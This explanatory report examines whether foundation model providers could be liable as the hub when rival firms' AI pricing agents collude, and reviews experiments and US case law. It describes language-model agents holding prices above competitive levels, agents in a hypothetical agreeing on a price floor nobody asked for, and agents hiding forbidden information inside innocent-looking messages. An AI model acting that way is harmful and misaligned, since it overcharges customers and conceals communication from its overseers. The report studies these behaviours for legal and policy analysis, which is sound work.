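# Foundation model providers as the hub when customers' AI agents coordinate harmfully

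## When rival firms' agents run on one model

A hub-and-spoke conspiracy is a cartel that competitors run through a shared business partner, such as a supplier or a software vendor, instead of dealing with one another directly. The partner is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim.

Companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other firms build products, are a new candidate for the hub. Businesses increasingly hand prices, bids and purchasing to AI agents, meaning software in which a model takes actions with little human input, and many of those agents run on the same few models. Suppose that rival firms' agents end up keeping prices high together. The rivals may never have spoken to each other, yet they all depend on one model company. Whether that company is liable turns largely on what it controls,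 what it knows and how the prices came to match. (Agreements among AI companies about their own development, for instance a joint limit on training, raise a different question.)

### From the provider to the final price

Up to four companies are involved when an agent sets a price. The provider trains the model and supplies it to others. A cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs the model on its own servers and bills for its use. An application developer builds the model into a product for a particular industry, such as a dispatch and pricing tool for couriers. The deployer uses the resulting agent in its own business. Some deployers buy directly from the provider.

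Control is spread along the same chain. The provider determines the model's weights, the numerical parameters that govern how it responds to an input, and writes the terms of use. Whoever builds the agent, often the application developer, chooses the tools and data feeds it can reach and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any particular task. The deployer supplies its own cost, booking and sales records, states the goal, and decides whether the agent's price takes effect immediately or waits for a manager's approval. The deployer therefore controls the final price, at least as long as it keeps checking the agent's prices.

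Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude*, from September 2026, offers retailers ready-made code for a merchant agent that recommends prices and promotions based on the store's own sales history. By default, when the agent proposes a change unprompted, a person must approve it before it takes effect. Retailers can customise the code, so a given store may not keep this step.

In other products the deployer knows less about what it is using. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot's software selects the model automatically, and only from OpenAI's models. Agents need approval by default, but those started by a trigger, such as a change in a database, can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting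 agents as joint products of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index rely on one of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The index leaves out specialised tools, so it does not measure what pricing software runs on. Still, if four rivals each pick from three families, at least two of them must pick the same one. All four would match about one time in 27 if their choices were independent and evenly spread, but a match would be far more likely if a popular vendor served the whole trade and built on one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) starts from a mixed market, in which two neighbouring hardware stores use pricing assistants that run on different models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. The adoption rate, which is the share of competitors in a market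 that use the same tool or model, therefore has to be established case by case.

How much the provider can see depends first on where the model runs. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the provider or a reseller operates, but the provider can't always read it. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, AWS copies the provider's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and according to AWS's *Data protection* page, the provider has no access to customers' prompts or the model's answers. Some recent Claude models are subject to human review, but under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does the review and Anthropic does not receive the content. AWS customers can also buy Claude models through a second service, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, where Anthropic runs the models and processes the data itself. Two courier firms could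 therefore rent the same model through AWS while Anthropic has access to only one firm's requests.

These arrangements are set by contract and can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. AWS now labels that sharing mode a legacy setting and says it transfers no data.

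Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers "open-weight" to "open source" because developers usually keep the training code and data private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can centrally monitor, moderate or recall such a model. In the paper's example, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, but it cannot recall the copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company that hosts its model can push a fix to every user at once, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. If the couriers all downloaded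 their model, its developer might not know that any of them used it. A cloud firm that hosted the model for them could know more about their use than the developer.

### Coordination against third parties

Firms often coordinate lawfully, for instance when they agree on technical standards or share a warehouse. Coordination is harmful when rivals gain at the expense of people outside the group, whether customers, suppliers or workers. Harmful coordination takes several forms, and an agent could carry out any of them if it controlled the relevant decision.

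In price fixing, the simplest case, the couriers all charge at least $9 a parcel. In bid rigging, they collude over a tender, such as a retailer's contract for a year's deliveries. Collins (2026), in notes for an antitrust course at Georgetown University, describes the version for a single contract, in which one member bids above the competitive price, the others bid higher still or stay out, and the winner compensates them. The couriers divide a market when each keeps to its own districts. In a joint refusal to deal, or boycott, all four might decline to serve a website that compares their prices. *Illegal Business Practices*, a guide from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a closely similar case in which California car dealers boycotted a newspaper to stop it from telling readers how to use wholesale price information.

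The FTC's definition of price fixing also includes any agreement among competing buyers on what they will pay, or among competing employers on wages. This would cover four couriers whose agents held down drivers' pay per delivery, even if parcel prices did not change.

### Pooled data, messages and like responses

*AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes several ways algorithms can bring about collusion, using scenarios from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. In the simplest, people agree on a cartel and use software to carry it out, as two online poster sellers did on Amazon's marketplace in a 2016 case. Their agreement would have been illegal with or without the software. Agents could also reach the same result by three routes that involve no agreement between people, and these raise harder questions.

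One route to coordination is pooled data, where competitors give a common supplier unpublished information and the supplier combines it to advise each of them. American renters and the US government have accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, of doing this. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts the complaint's allegation that competing landlords supplied signed lease prices and expected occupancy, and that the software used the combined data to recommend a rent for each apartment. Such figures reveal what a rival actually charges and how badly it needs customers, which a public price list does not show. Running rivals' agents on one model does not by itself pool their data. An agent that works out a price for one courier uses what that courier or its software supplied, unless someone connects the accounts or trains the model on customers' data.

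Agents can also send each other messages, often for good reason. A courier's agent, for example, may need to hand over parcels to a partner or bargain with a warehouse. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) drew attention to a February 2026 thread on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, in which an agent urged others to stop building tools and start building cartels. The thread drew hundreds of replies, but the scheme involved trading votes on the site and launching a digital token, so it is weak evidence about agents that sell real goods. The CMA cites more troubling laboratory work, in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

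The remaining route requires no contact between the agents. Each agent sees only public prices, but because the agents run on one model, they tend to read the same situation in the same way. Suppose a courier's agent is considering a price cut. The cut is profitable only if rivals are slow to match it. If this agent would match a rival's cut immediately, and the rivals' agents reason as it does, they would match its cut too, so it would gain little by cutting and the high price stands. Economists call this tacit coordination, in which rivals keep prices high without an agreement by anticipating each other's reactions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents in laboratory markets have reached prices above the competitive level in this way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues,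 2026) shows that the result also depends on how each firm sets up its agent.

### The need for concerted action

High prices are not illegal in themselves. Section 1 of the U.S. Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and each of these requires at least two parties acting together. The offence is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by their associations, and concerted practices whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. The firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competing, but they don't settle terms. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar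 prohibition.

US courts treat price fixing, bid rigging and market division as illegal per se, condemning them without asking whether they did any damage or had a good purpose. A defendant in such a case therefore cannot argue that the price was fair. Most other dealings among competitors fall under the rule of reason, an inquiry into their purpose, their effect and any business justification, which the FTC describes as fact-intensive. Article 101 similarly distinguishes restrictions by object from restrictions by effect. Its third paragraph exempts agreements that improve production or distribution and pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, provided they restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place.

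Tacit coordination usually does not violate these rules, even though customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel. In the United States, parallel action does not violate section 1, even when each firm knows how the others are likely to respond. Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) traces this rule to *Theatre Enterprises*, a 1954 Supreme Court decision. A practical reason for the rule is that a seller with three rivals cannot help noticing their prices, and a court would struggle to write an order telling it to ignore them when setting its own.

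Parallel conduct, in which competitors do the same thing at about the same time, therefore proves little on its own. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that rested on it. Under the Court's test, quoted in Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*, a plaintiff must put the conduct in a context that suggests "a preceding agreement". Lawyers call the facts that supply this context "plus factors". The handbook *Dealing with Competitors* gives a typical pattern, in which firms have an opportunity to conspire and then make similar moves that would be against each firm's interest if it acted alone.

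This framework is hard to apply to agents that message each other, because the contact is real but no employee took part in it. Addleshaw Goddard considers that holding the firms responsible for missing safeguards would be novel, but fairly easy to reconcile with existing European and UK cases on exchanges of sensitive information. It doubts that the current rules are enough for agents that never communicate. The CMA can still open a market investigation in such cases and remedy the effects of coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding.

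### Four courier firms

In a hypothetical example, four courier firms serve one city, and each uses an agent that runs on the same provider's model. Carrying a parcel costs a firm $6. When all four charge the same price p, in dollars, each carries 4,000 × (14 − p) parcels a month. The example assumes a competitive price of $8, which leaves $2 a parcel towards vans and depots. A single owner of all four firms would charge $10, which maximizes the margin multiplied by the number of parcels. The observed price is $9.

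| Common price | Parcels per firm | Parcels in total | Profit of all four, before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 (competitive) | 24,000 | 96,000 | $192,000 |
| $9 (observed) | 20,000 | 80,000 | $240,000 |
| $10 (joint monopoly) | 16,000 | 64,000 | $256,000 |

At the supracompetitive price of $9, customers overpay by $1 on each of 80,000 parcels, or $80,000 a month. Another 16,000 parcels go unsent, although their senders would have paid at least $8 each and carrying them would have cost $6 each. The firms together earn $48,000 more than they would under competition, while a perfect cartel would earn $64,000 more. The collusion index, the share of the cartel's extra profit that the firms capture, is therefore 0.75.

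The formula holds only while the prices are equal. A firm that cut its price to $8.80 would take parcels from the other three, and under ordinary competition that temptation pulls the price back down. Something keeps the four at $9, and it differs from case to case:

- Case 1: Each agent reads the rivals' public prices and sets its own firm's price. The agents exchange no messages, and the provider sells access to the model and nothing more.
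- Case 2: The agents message each other, at first to hand over parcels that another firm's van is better placed to deliver. In the course of this they settle on a floor price of $9, which nobody at any of the firms asked for.
- Case 3: The provider also sells a pricing product. It collects each firm's non-public prices and bookings, pools them, and uses the pool to recommend a price to each firm.
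- Case 4: The agents work as in Case 1, from public prices and without messages. The provider, however, advertises an end to price wars, and its sales staff tell each courier that its three rivals have signed up.

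## Whether sharing a model makes rivals' agents coordinate

In Case 1 of the courier example, the four agents exchange no messages and see only public prices, but they all run on the same model. Sharing a model could help hold the price at $9 in two ways. The firms might get similar advice, so their prices match without any of them intending it. Or the agents might predict one another better, so each avoids cutting its price because it expects the others to follow. The main mathematical treatment covers similar advice, while most of the experiments test anticipated reactions.

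### The collusion index

Economists often report the result of a pricing experiment with the collusion index from the courier example, written Δ:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

All three profits are averages per firm. "Competitive" here means the Nash equilibrium of a single round, the prices at which no firm could earn more by changing only its own price. These prices are usually somewhat above cost, because not all customers would switch supplier to save a cent.

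The couriers' index is 0.75, because each earns $60,000 a month, compared with $48,000 under competition and $64,000 under joint monopoly. The same index calculated with prices is (9 − 8) / (10 − 8), or 0.5. The two differ because profit rises quickly just above the competitive price and levels off near the monopoly price, so the first dollar of overcharge brings in three quarters of the possible extra profit.

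The profit-based index is misleading when prices go too high. If the couriers charged $12, each would carry only 8,000 parcels and earn $48,000, the same as it earns under competition. Δ would be zero, although customers would pay $4 more per parcel. A low index indicates competition only if prices are also low.

### Two sellers, one model

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, give the fullest theory of how similar advice could raise prices. Two sellers ask the same pre-trained model each round whether to price high or low, and both follow the answer. Profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which measures how attractive high prices are. With r = 1.5, a seller earns the following:

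| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller prices low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by pricing low, whatever the rival does. But both sellers earn more when both price high than when both price low, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Two parameters describe the model. The propensity, θ, is the probability that the model is in a high-price mode in a given round. The mode is the same for both sellers. The output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches the model's mode. It ranges from 0.5, where the advice is noise, to 1. Randomness in the model's text generation and managers who override the advice both lower it.

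Suppose that θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.85. A seller advised to price high then has a 74.5% chance that its rival received the same advice. Sellers advised to price high earn an average profit of 2.62, while those advised to price low earn 2.38. High prices look better in the records only because the sellers' advice is correlated. A seller advised to price high could have earned more in every one of those rounds by pricing low. If the two sellers received unrelated advice, each with a 50% chance of being told to price high, the averages would be 2.25 for high prices and 2.75 for low prices.

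The provider now retrains the model. After each batch of rounds it compares the average profit that followed high and low advice, and it shifts θ towards whichever did better. Where this process ends up depends on whether ρ exceeds a threshold:

critical fidelity = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) / r))

For r = 1.5, the threshold for ρ is about 0.789. Below it, the sellers often receive different advice, the low-priced seller earns more in those rounds, and retraining drives θ to zero from any starting point. Above it, competitive and collusive pricing are both stable, and which one the model reaches depends on its starting θ. At ρ = 0.85, a model that starts with θ below about 0.154 drifts to low prices, while one that starts higher drifts to a θ of about 0.846. θ stops short of 1 because, once nearly all advice is high, the rare seller told to price low usually faces a high-priced rival and earns 3.5.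 At perfect fidelity, the sellers never receive different advice, and θ climbs to 1.

Larger batches led to collusion more often in Cao and Hu's simulations. They simulated 20 runs for each of four batch sizes, all starting at θ = 0.5 with ρ = 0.85. The share of runs that ended at the collusive level was 15% with one round per batch, 70% with four, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64. A run of bad luck can push the model into competitive pricing, and larger batches average out that noise. Cao and Hu conclude that infrequent retraining could make collusion more likely, as could the common practice of making a model's output less random by setting its temperature close to zero.

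This argument depends mainly on the provider retraining the model on the sellers' outcomes. If the provider never feeds prices and profits back into the model, θ doesn't change. The sellers' prices still move together, but nothing pushes them up. As evidence that providers collect such data, Cao and Hu cite Google's default setting for Gemini, Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms, and an xAI programme that gives developers $150 a month in credits for sharing theirs. The Google and Anthropic examples concern consumer accounts, and developers choose whether to join xAI's programme. On Amazon Bedrock, the provider ordinarily has no access to a courier's prompts. A provider would also have to learn what the sellers earned and reward the model for raising it. Cao and Hu answer that prices are often public and that a seller's continued use of the advice suggests it was profitable, but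 these signals are much weaker than the profit figures in their equations.

The common mode is also a strong assumption, because two separate requests to a real model share its weights but not a random draw. The advice would be correlated only to the extent that both requests described similar conditions and the model reacted to them in the same way. If the model drew a new mode for each seller, low prices would earn 0.5 more on average at any propensity and fidelity, and retraining would always end in competition.

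The theory therefore fits Case 1 poorly, since that provider only sells access to the model. It fits Case 3 better, where the provider collects every courier's prices and bookings, if the provider also retrains the model on the results. Cao and Hu's June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, drops the word "collusion" from the title. It adds that weakening the link between the model's tendency and the prices actually charged, including by using different providers, makes the market more competitive. The theory covers only two sellers, and the January version left open whether more sellers would raise or lower the threshold.

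### Laboratory markets with one model on every side

In the experiments, nobody retrains the model between rounds, so the agents can reach high prices only by reacting to what they see. This makes the studies a better guide to Case 1.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, latest version August 2026) put language-model agents into a simulated market that Calvano and colleagues (2020) introduced to study an older kind of pricing algorithm. Several later studies use the same market. Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, each through its own GPT-4 agent. Every round, each agent receives up to 100 rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, writes notes for its next turn, and then sets a price. The agents cannot send messages, and nobody tells them how demand works or that the rival is a machine. Their instructions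 are to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of coordination.

The researchers tried two wordings, with 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. With the profit-focused wording, the firms earned close to monopoly profit and sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. With the wording about undercutting, the reported profits imply a Δ of about 0.55. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2. The average profit was 27.19, against 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so Δ was about 0.43. This was less complete coordination than before, but prices were still far from competitive.

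To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's margin. They also found that an agent tended to lower its price after its rival did and raise it after a rise, more strongly under the prompt wording that produced higher prices. Both results fit an agent that avoids undercutting its rival because it expects retaliation. Prompt wording also affected bids in a two-bidder auction. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below what the item was worth to them and kept about 11.5% of its value as profit, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

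These results show that agents need neither retraining nor messages to coordinate. They provide little evidence about the effect of sharing a model, because both firms used the same model, GPT-4 or GPT-5.2, in every pricing run, and there was no market with different models for comparison. The closest test gave each firm in a market a different one of the two wordings. Both firms still charged more than the competitive price, and the firm with the wording about undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more.

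*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* uses the same kind of market to test how well coordination survives when the firms differ. Most of its agents run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Each condition has ten runs. A "patient" agent is instructed to value the next round's profit at 95% of this round's, and a "short-sighted" one to consider only the current round. The competitive price is $1.47.

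| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | $1.58 | 8% |

In the first four rows the same model runs both firms, yet the overcharge ranges from 22% to nothing. The goal each firm gives its agent and the data it supplies can remove most of the effect. The smaller model in the fifth row barely changed the price, although the market took more than twice as long to settle. This is a weak test of mixing models because both versions derive from DeepSeek-R1. The last row pairs an agent with a program that uses Q-learning, an older technique that learns prices by trial and error.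 That pair never settled on a stable price, which suggests that an agent has trouble coordinating with a rival that does not respond to its signals.

The size of these drops depends on the model. In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level. Unequal patience reduced the markup to 36% and unequal data reduced it to 42%, so a large overcharge remained in both cases.

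Bichler and colleagues varied how the model sets prices. They used a more competitive setting in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, which normally forces prices down to about cost. Agents that set one price every round, using the full record of both firms' prices, could still keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents received only a summary of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, produced a set of probabilities from which the software drew the prices. Against copies of themselves, these agents moved towards competitive prices. The second design also costs less to run because it calls the model less often, so firms selling cheap goods may prefer it for reasons unrelated to competition law.

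Not every experiment produces high prices. Keystone, a consultancy, used the same demand formula as Fish and colleagues and ran its duopolies for 3,000 rounds. It summed up the outcome as "autonomous competitiveness", though the models it used, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old.

Agents coordinate more easily when they can exchange messages, as the couriers' agents do in Case 2. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, reviewed by Cao and Hu, agents took up to 400 rounds to collude without messages but formed price agreements within 30 rounds when they could communicate. Neves and Bussmann (2026) report in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that prices in a simulated duopoly were above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and that communication strengthened the effect. Agents that can talk have less need to guess what a rival will do, so sharing a model should matter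 less to them. Collusion with messages also occurs with a range of models. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues, in a setting outside markets, where it emerged in 94% of runs across ten models.

### The same model, or a model that prices high

To isolate the effect of sharing a model, an experiment has to compare markets where every seller uses the same model with markets that mix models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* does this with four sellers and the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Every combination of models ran 20 times for 200 rounds, without messages between sellers. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

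| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
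| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The profit index is misleading in one case, the GPT-only market, where it is negative because prices rose so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

Mixed markets have an average index of 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a gap that could easily be chance. If sharing a model were the main cause of high prices, mixed markets would have clearly lower indices. GPT agents also make the comparison harder to interpret, because they kept moving their prices and prevented most markets from settling. When the markets with GPT agents are excluded, the three remaining uniform markets average 0.58 and the three mixed ones 0.66. The market with the highest index was split between two providers.

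How each model sets prices explains more than whether rivals share a model. Every Gemini agent in the study opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, regardless of their rivals. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped changing. Since Gemini started highest, markets with two or more Gemini agents tended to settle at higher prices. Adding two Gemini agents to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73.

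The market with one agent of each kind is the best evidence that variety helps, with an index of 0.02, well below the uniform average. But it also contains a GPT agent and only one Gemini agent, so variety may not be the reason for the low index. The evidence on individual mixtures is also weak, because none of the seven effects passes the paper's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

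Sharing a model does give agents a common starting point. When all four agents ran on Gemini, they posted the same price in the first round, before any had seen a rival's price. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, the price stayed at 3.00 to the end, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. No cartel would choose that outcome. Identical prices from copies of one model can therefore reflect a shared tendency, even one that reduces the firms' profits.

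The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that retaliation generally explains high prices. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. In a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged six cents less on average and reached an index of 0.87, against 0.59 for the Gemini agents. Inertia kept the price high, and the firm that raised it gained least. A courier whose manager noticed such inertia could charge $8.80 and take parcels from its rivals without provoking a response, so the high price may not last once people notice the inertia.

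*Who Leads and Who Collects* describes similar evidence on mixed markets from a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which two firms chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different providers coordinated about as much as pairs of the same model. One possible reason is that different companies' models resemble each other. Cao and Hu note that providers train on overlapping public texts, that companies often build smaller models by imitating leading ones, and that human raters everywhere reward similar answers. However, *Sticky Collusion* cites some contrary evidence from a study of workplace tasks, in which models from one family made the same choice more often than others when they could not communicate.

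Making the same choice helps firms match prices, but some forms of collusion require them to act differently. To divide the city, each courier's agent would have to pick a different district. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that in symmetric games where players gain by choosing differently, learning agents that start out identical cannot settle into separate roles, and it reports supporting experiments with language models. An initial difference between the firms can help their agents separate. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, two firms sold two goods and each had a cost advantage in one. Without exchanging messages, the firms' GPT agents each withdrew from the good that the rival made more cheaply. If all four couriers used the same model, they might find it easier to reach a common price but harder to divide territory, unless the locations of their depots already gave the agents a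 way to choose separate districts.

In these experiments, a shared model is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices. But a provider's model can still raise prices in a market where only half the sellers use it, if it usually starts with a high price and rarely responds to price cuts.

### From laboratory duopolies to real markets

Most of these experiments have two sellers. Adding more greatly weakens coordination, but five sellers did not restore competition in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Patient agents in that paper priced 36% above the two-seller competitive price of $1.47 when there were three sellers, 11% above it with four and 3% above it with five, and the five-seller markets never settled. These percentages understate the overcharge because the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives about $1.33 for four sellers and $1.31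 for five, so the observed prices of $1.63 and $1.51 were roughly 23% and 15% too high.

The Claude and Gemini results in *Who Leads and Who Collects* show near-monopoly profits with four sellers, so no single number of sellers is safe for every model. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction among models can amplify or reverse a single model's preferences, and that these effects do not change in proportion to group size, so a result for two agents is a poor basis for predicting what eight would do.

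Laboratory markets are also more orderly than real ones. Costs and demand are normally fixed, no new firm enters, and each agent usually sees every rival's exact price. Fish and colleagues tested some departures from these conditions, including random changes in demand and products of unequal quality, and prices stayed high. They acknowledge that their market still leaves out many real-world complexities. Real couriers negotiate discounts that rivals cannot see, which resembles the unequal-data condition in which the overcharge fell to 7%. Couriers also have human managers, different software and different goals.

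Other differences could make coordination worse in real markets than in the laboratory. Deployed agents may have email, web search and other channels that are unavailable in the laboratory. Models may also cooperate more when a task is presented as real. Cao and Hu cite a 2025 study by Robinson and Burden in which models cooperated 98% of the time when the researchers presented a game as a real business situation, but 37% of the time when they presented the same rules as imaginary.

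There is little field evidence on language-model agents. The best-known study of older pricing software, by Assad and colleagues (2024), examined German petrol stations. Cao and Hu report that margins rose by 28% in local duopolies where both stations had adopted such software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that margins did not rise where only one had. This supports the idea that the adoption rate matters, but it does not show that both stations had to use the same program for margins to rise.

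### The same refusal from every firm

A shared model can also harm people when the agents aren't reacting to each other. Suppose the four couriers each use an agent to screen drivers, and each agent wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, about one in 10,000 qualified drivers who apply to all four firms is rejected by all of them. If the agents make identical errors, 1,000 are. Each firm makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but in the second the mistakes all fall on the same people, who have nowhere else to apply. A supplier seeking a contract from several retailers whose agents share a model faces the same risk.

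This looks like a boycott to an excluded driver, although no firm has considered what the others will do. Researchers described the problem before language-model agents existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when many firms adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall because they all miss the same opportunities. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that when decision-makers build on shared components, people rejected by one can be rejected by all. Cao and Hu, who summarise both papers, also cite work by Black and colleagues (2022) on models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different cases. Using several such models gives a rejected applicant another chance without reducing accuracy.

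The arithmetic assumes that the four agents see the same information and apply the same criteria. But one courier might require a clean driving record while another cares mainly about evening availability. Their agents would disagree about many applicants even if they ran on the same model, and the number of drivers rejected by all four would fall between one and 1,000.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to prices. It models two firms that each predict what a customer will pay and set an individual price. If one firm overestimates, the customer buys from the other for less, unless both overestimate because they rely on similar data or the same pre-trained model. Consumers therefore do worse as the firms' predictions become more correlated, even if the firms never react to each other's prices.

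Jo and colleagues also found that as customers become more sensitive to price, firms have a growing incentive to choose models strategically, accepting less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. A courier might then choose a model because its rivals use it, even though another model would predict the courier's own customers better.

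## What makes a hub liable

A company that sells to several rivals can break competition law along with them, even though it competes with none of them. The US rules on when this happens come mostly from court cases about ordinary goods, including cinema tickets, toys and e-books. In each case, the court had to decide whether the rivals had agreed with one another or had only made separate agreements with the same business partner.

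### Separate contracts and a common agreement

An agreement between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a toy maker and a shop, is vertical, while one between competitors is horizontal. A hub-and-spoke conspiracy combines vertical agreements between the hub and each spoke with a horizontal agreement among the spokes, called the rim. In *Howard Hess Dental Laboratories v. Dentsply* (2010), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the hub is generally the dominant buyer or supplier in its market. The vertical agreements are often written contracts that nobody denies, so the dispute is usually about the rim.

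A well-known use of the wheel image is in the U.S. Supreme Court fraud case *Kotteakos et al. v. United States* (1946). Simon Brown, who ran a lumber company, obtained federally insured home-renovation loans for other people for a 5% commission, knowing they would spend the money on something else. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, and a jury convicted seven. But the borrowers belonged to at least eight separate groups connected only through Brown. The Court described them as spokes meeting at a centre "without the rim of the wheel to enclose the spokes". It reversed the convictions before it, partly because the trial judge had let jurors count one conspirator's acts and statements against all the others.

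The missing rim did not clear Brown, who had pleaded guilty and had taken part in every fraud. It only limited each borrower's liability. In competition law a missing rim usually helps the hub much more, because a separate contract with each customer is often legal.

*Howard Hess* concerned Dentsply, the leading US maker of artificial teeth, which required its dealers to restrict their business with rival makers. The plaintiffs alleged that Dentsply and all the dealers had joined one plan to protect Dentsply's monopoly and keep prices high, and that every dealer knew the others had accepted the same terms. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs asserted this knowledge without supporting facts. The judges saw the logic of the claim that dealers would profit from high prices, but a dealer that cared only about its own business would have had the same reason to accept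 the terms.

A useful test is whether each firm would have signed even if it had expected its rivals to refuse. If so, identical contracts are weak evidence of a rim. A court can still condemn the contracts individually under the rule of reason if they do enough harm. The *Howard Hess* plaintiffs tried to fall back on this argument, but the court held them to their complaint, which had described a single joint conspiracy throughout. The court noted "arguably some support" for a "rimless" conspiracy but left open whether the theory was valid.

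### How courts found the rim

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), the hub was a customer. Interstate ran cinemas in six Texas cities and controlled every first-run theatre there except one in Houston. In July 1934 its manager wrote to eight film distributors, which handled about 75% of the first-class feature films shown nationwide. Each letter named all eight as addressees. The manager wrote that Interstate would keep showing the distributors' films at its top prices only if they stopped later-run cinemas from charging adults less than 25 cents in the evening and from showing Interstate's first-run pictures in double features. Most of the independent later-run cinemas that witnesses described charged 15 cents or less.

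There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the demands with each other, so the trial court inferred an agreement from the nature of the demands, the way the manager had made them, the nearly unanimous response and the lack of an innocent motive. A distributor that imposed the restrictions alone risked losing the business of the later-run cinemas, while all eight together could expect higher profits. *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* called this a "strong motive for concerted action". The letter addressed the risk of acting alone by showing each distributor that the other seven faced the same request. The Court also held it against the distributors that they offered only weak evidence in their defence when stronger evidence was available. Interstate knew about the common plan because its own manager had proposed it, and it gained protection from cheaper cinemas.

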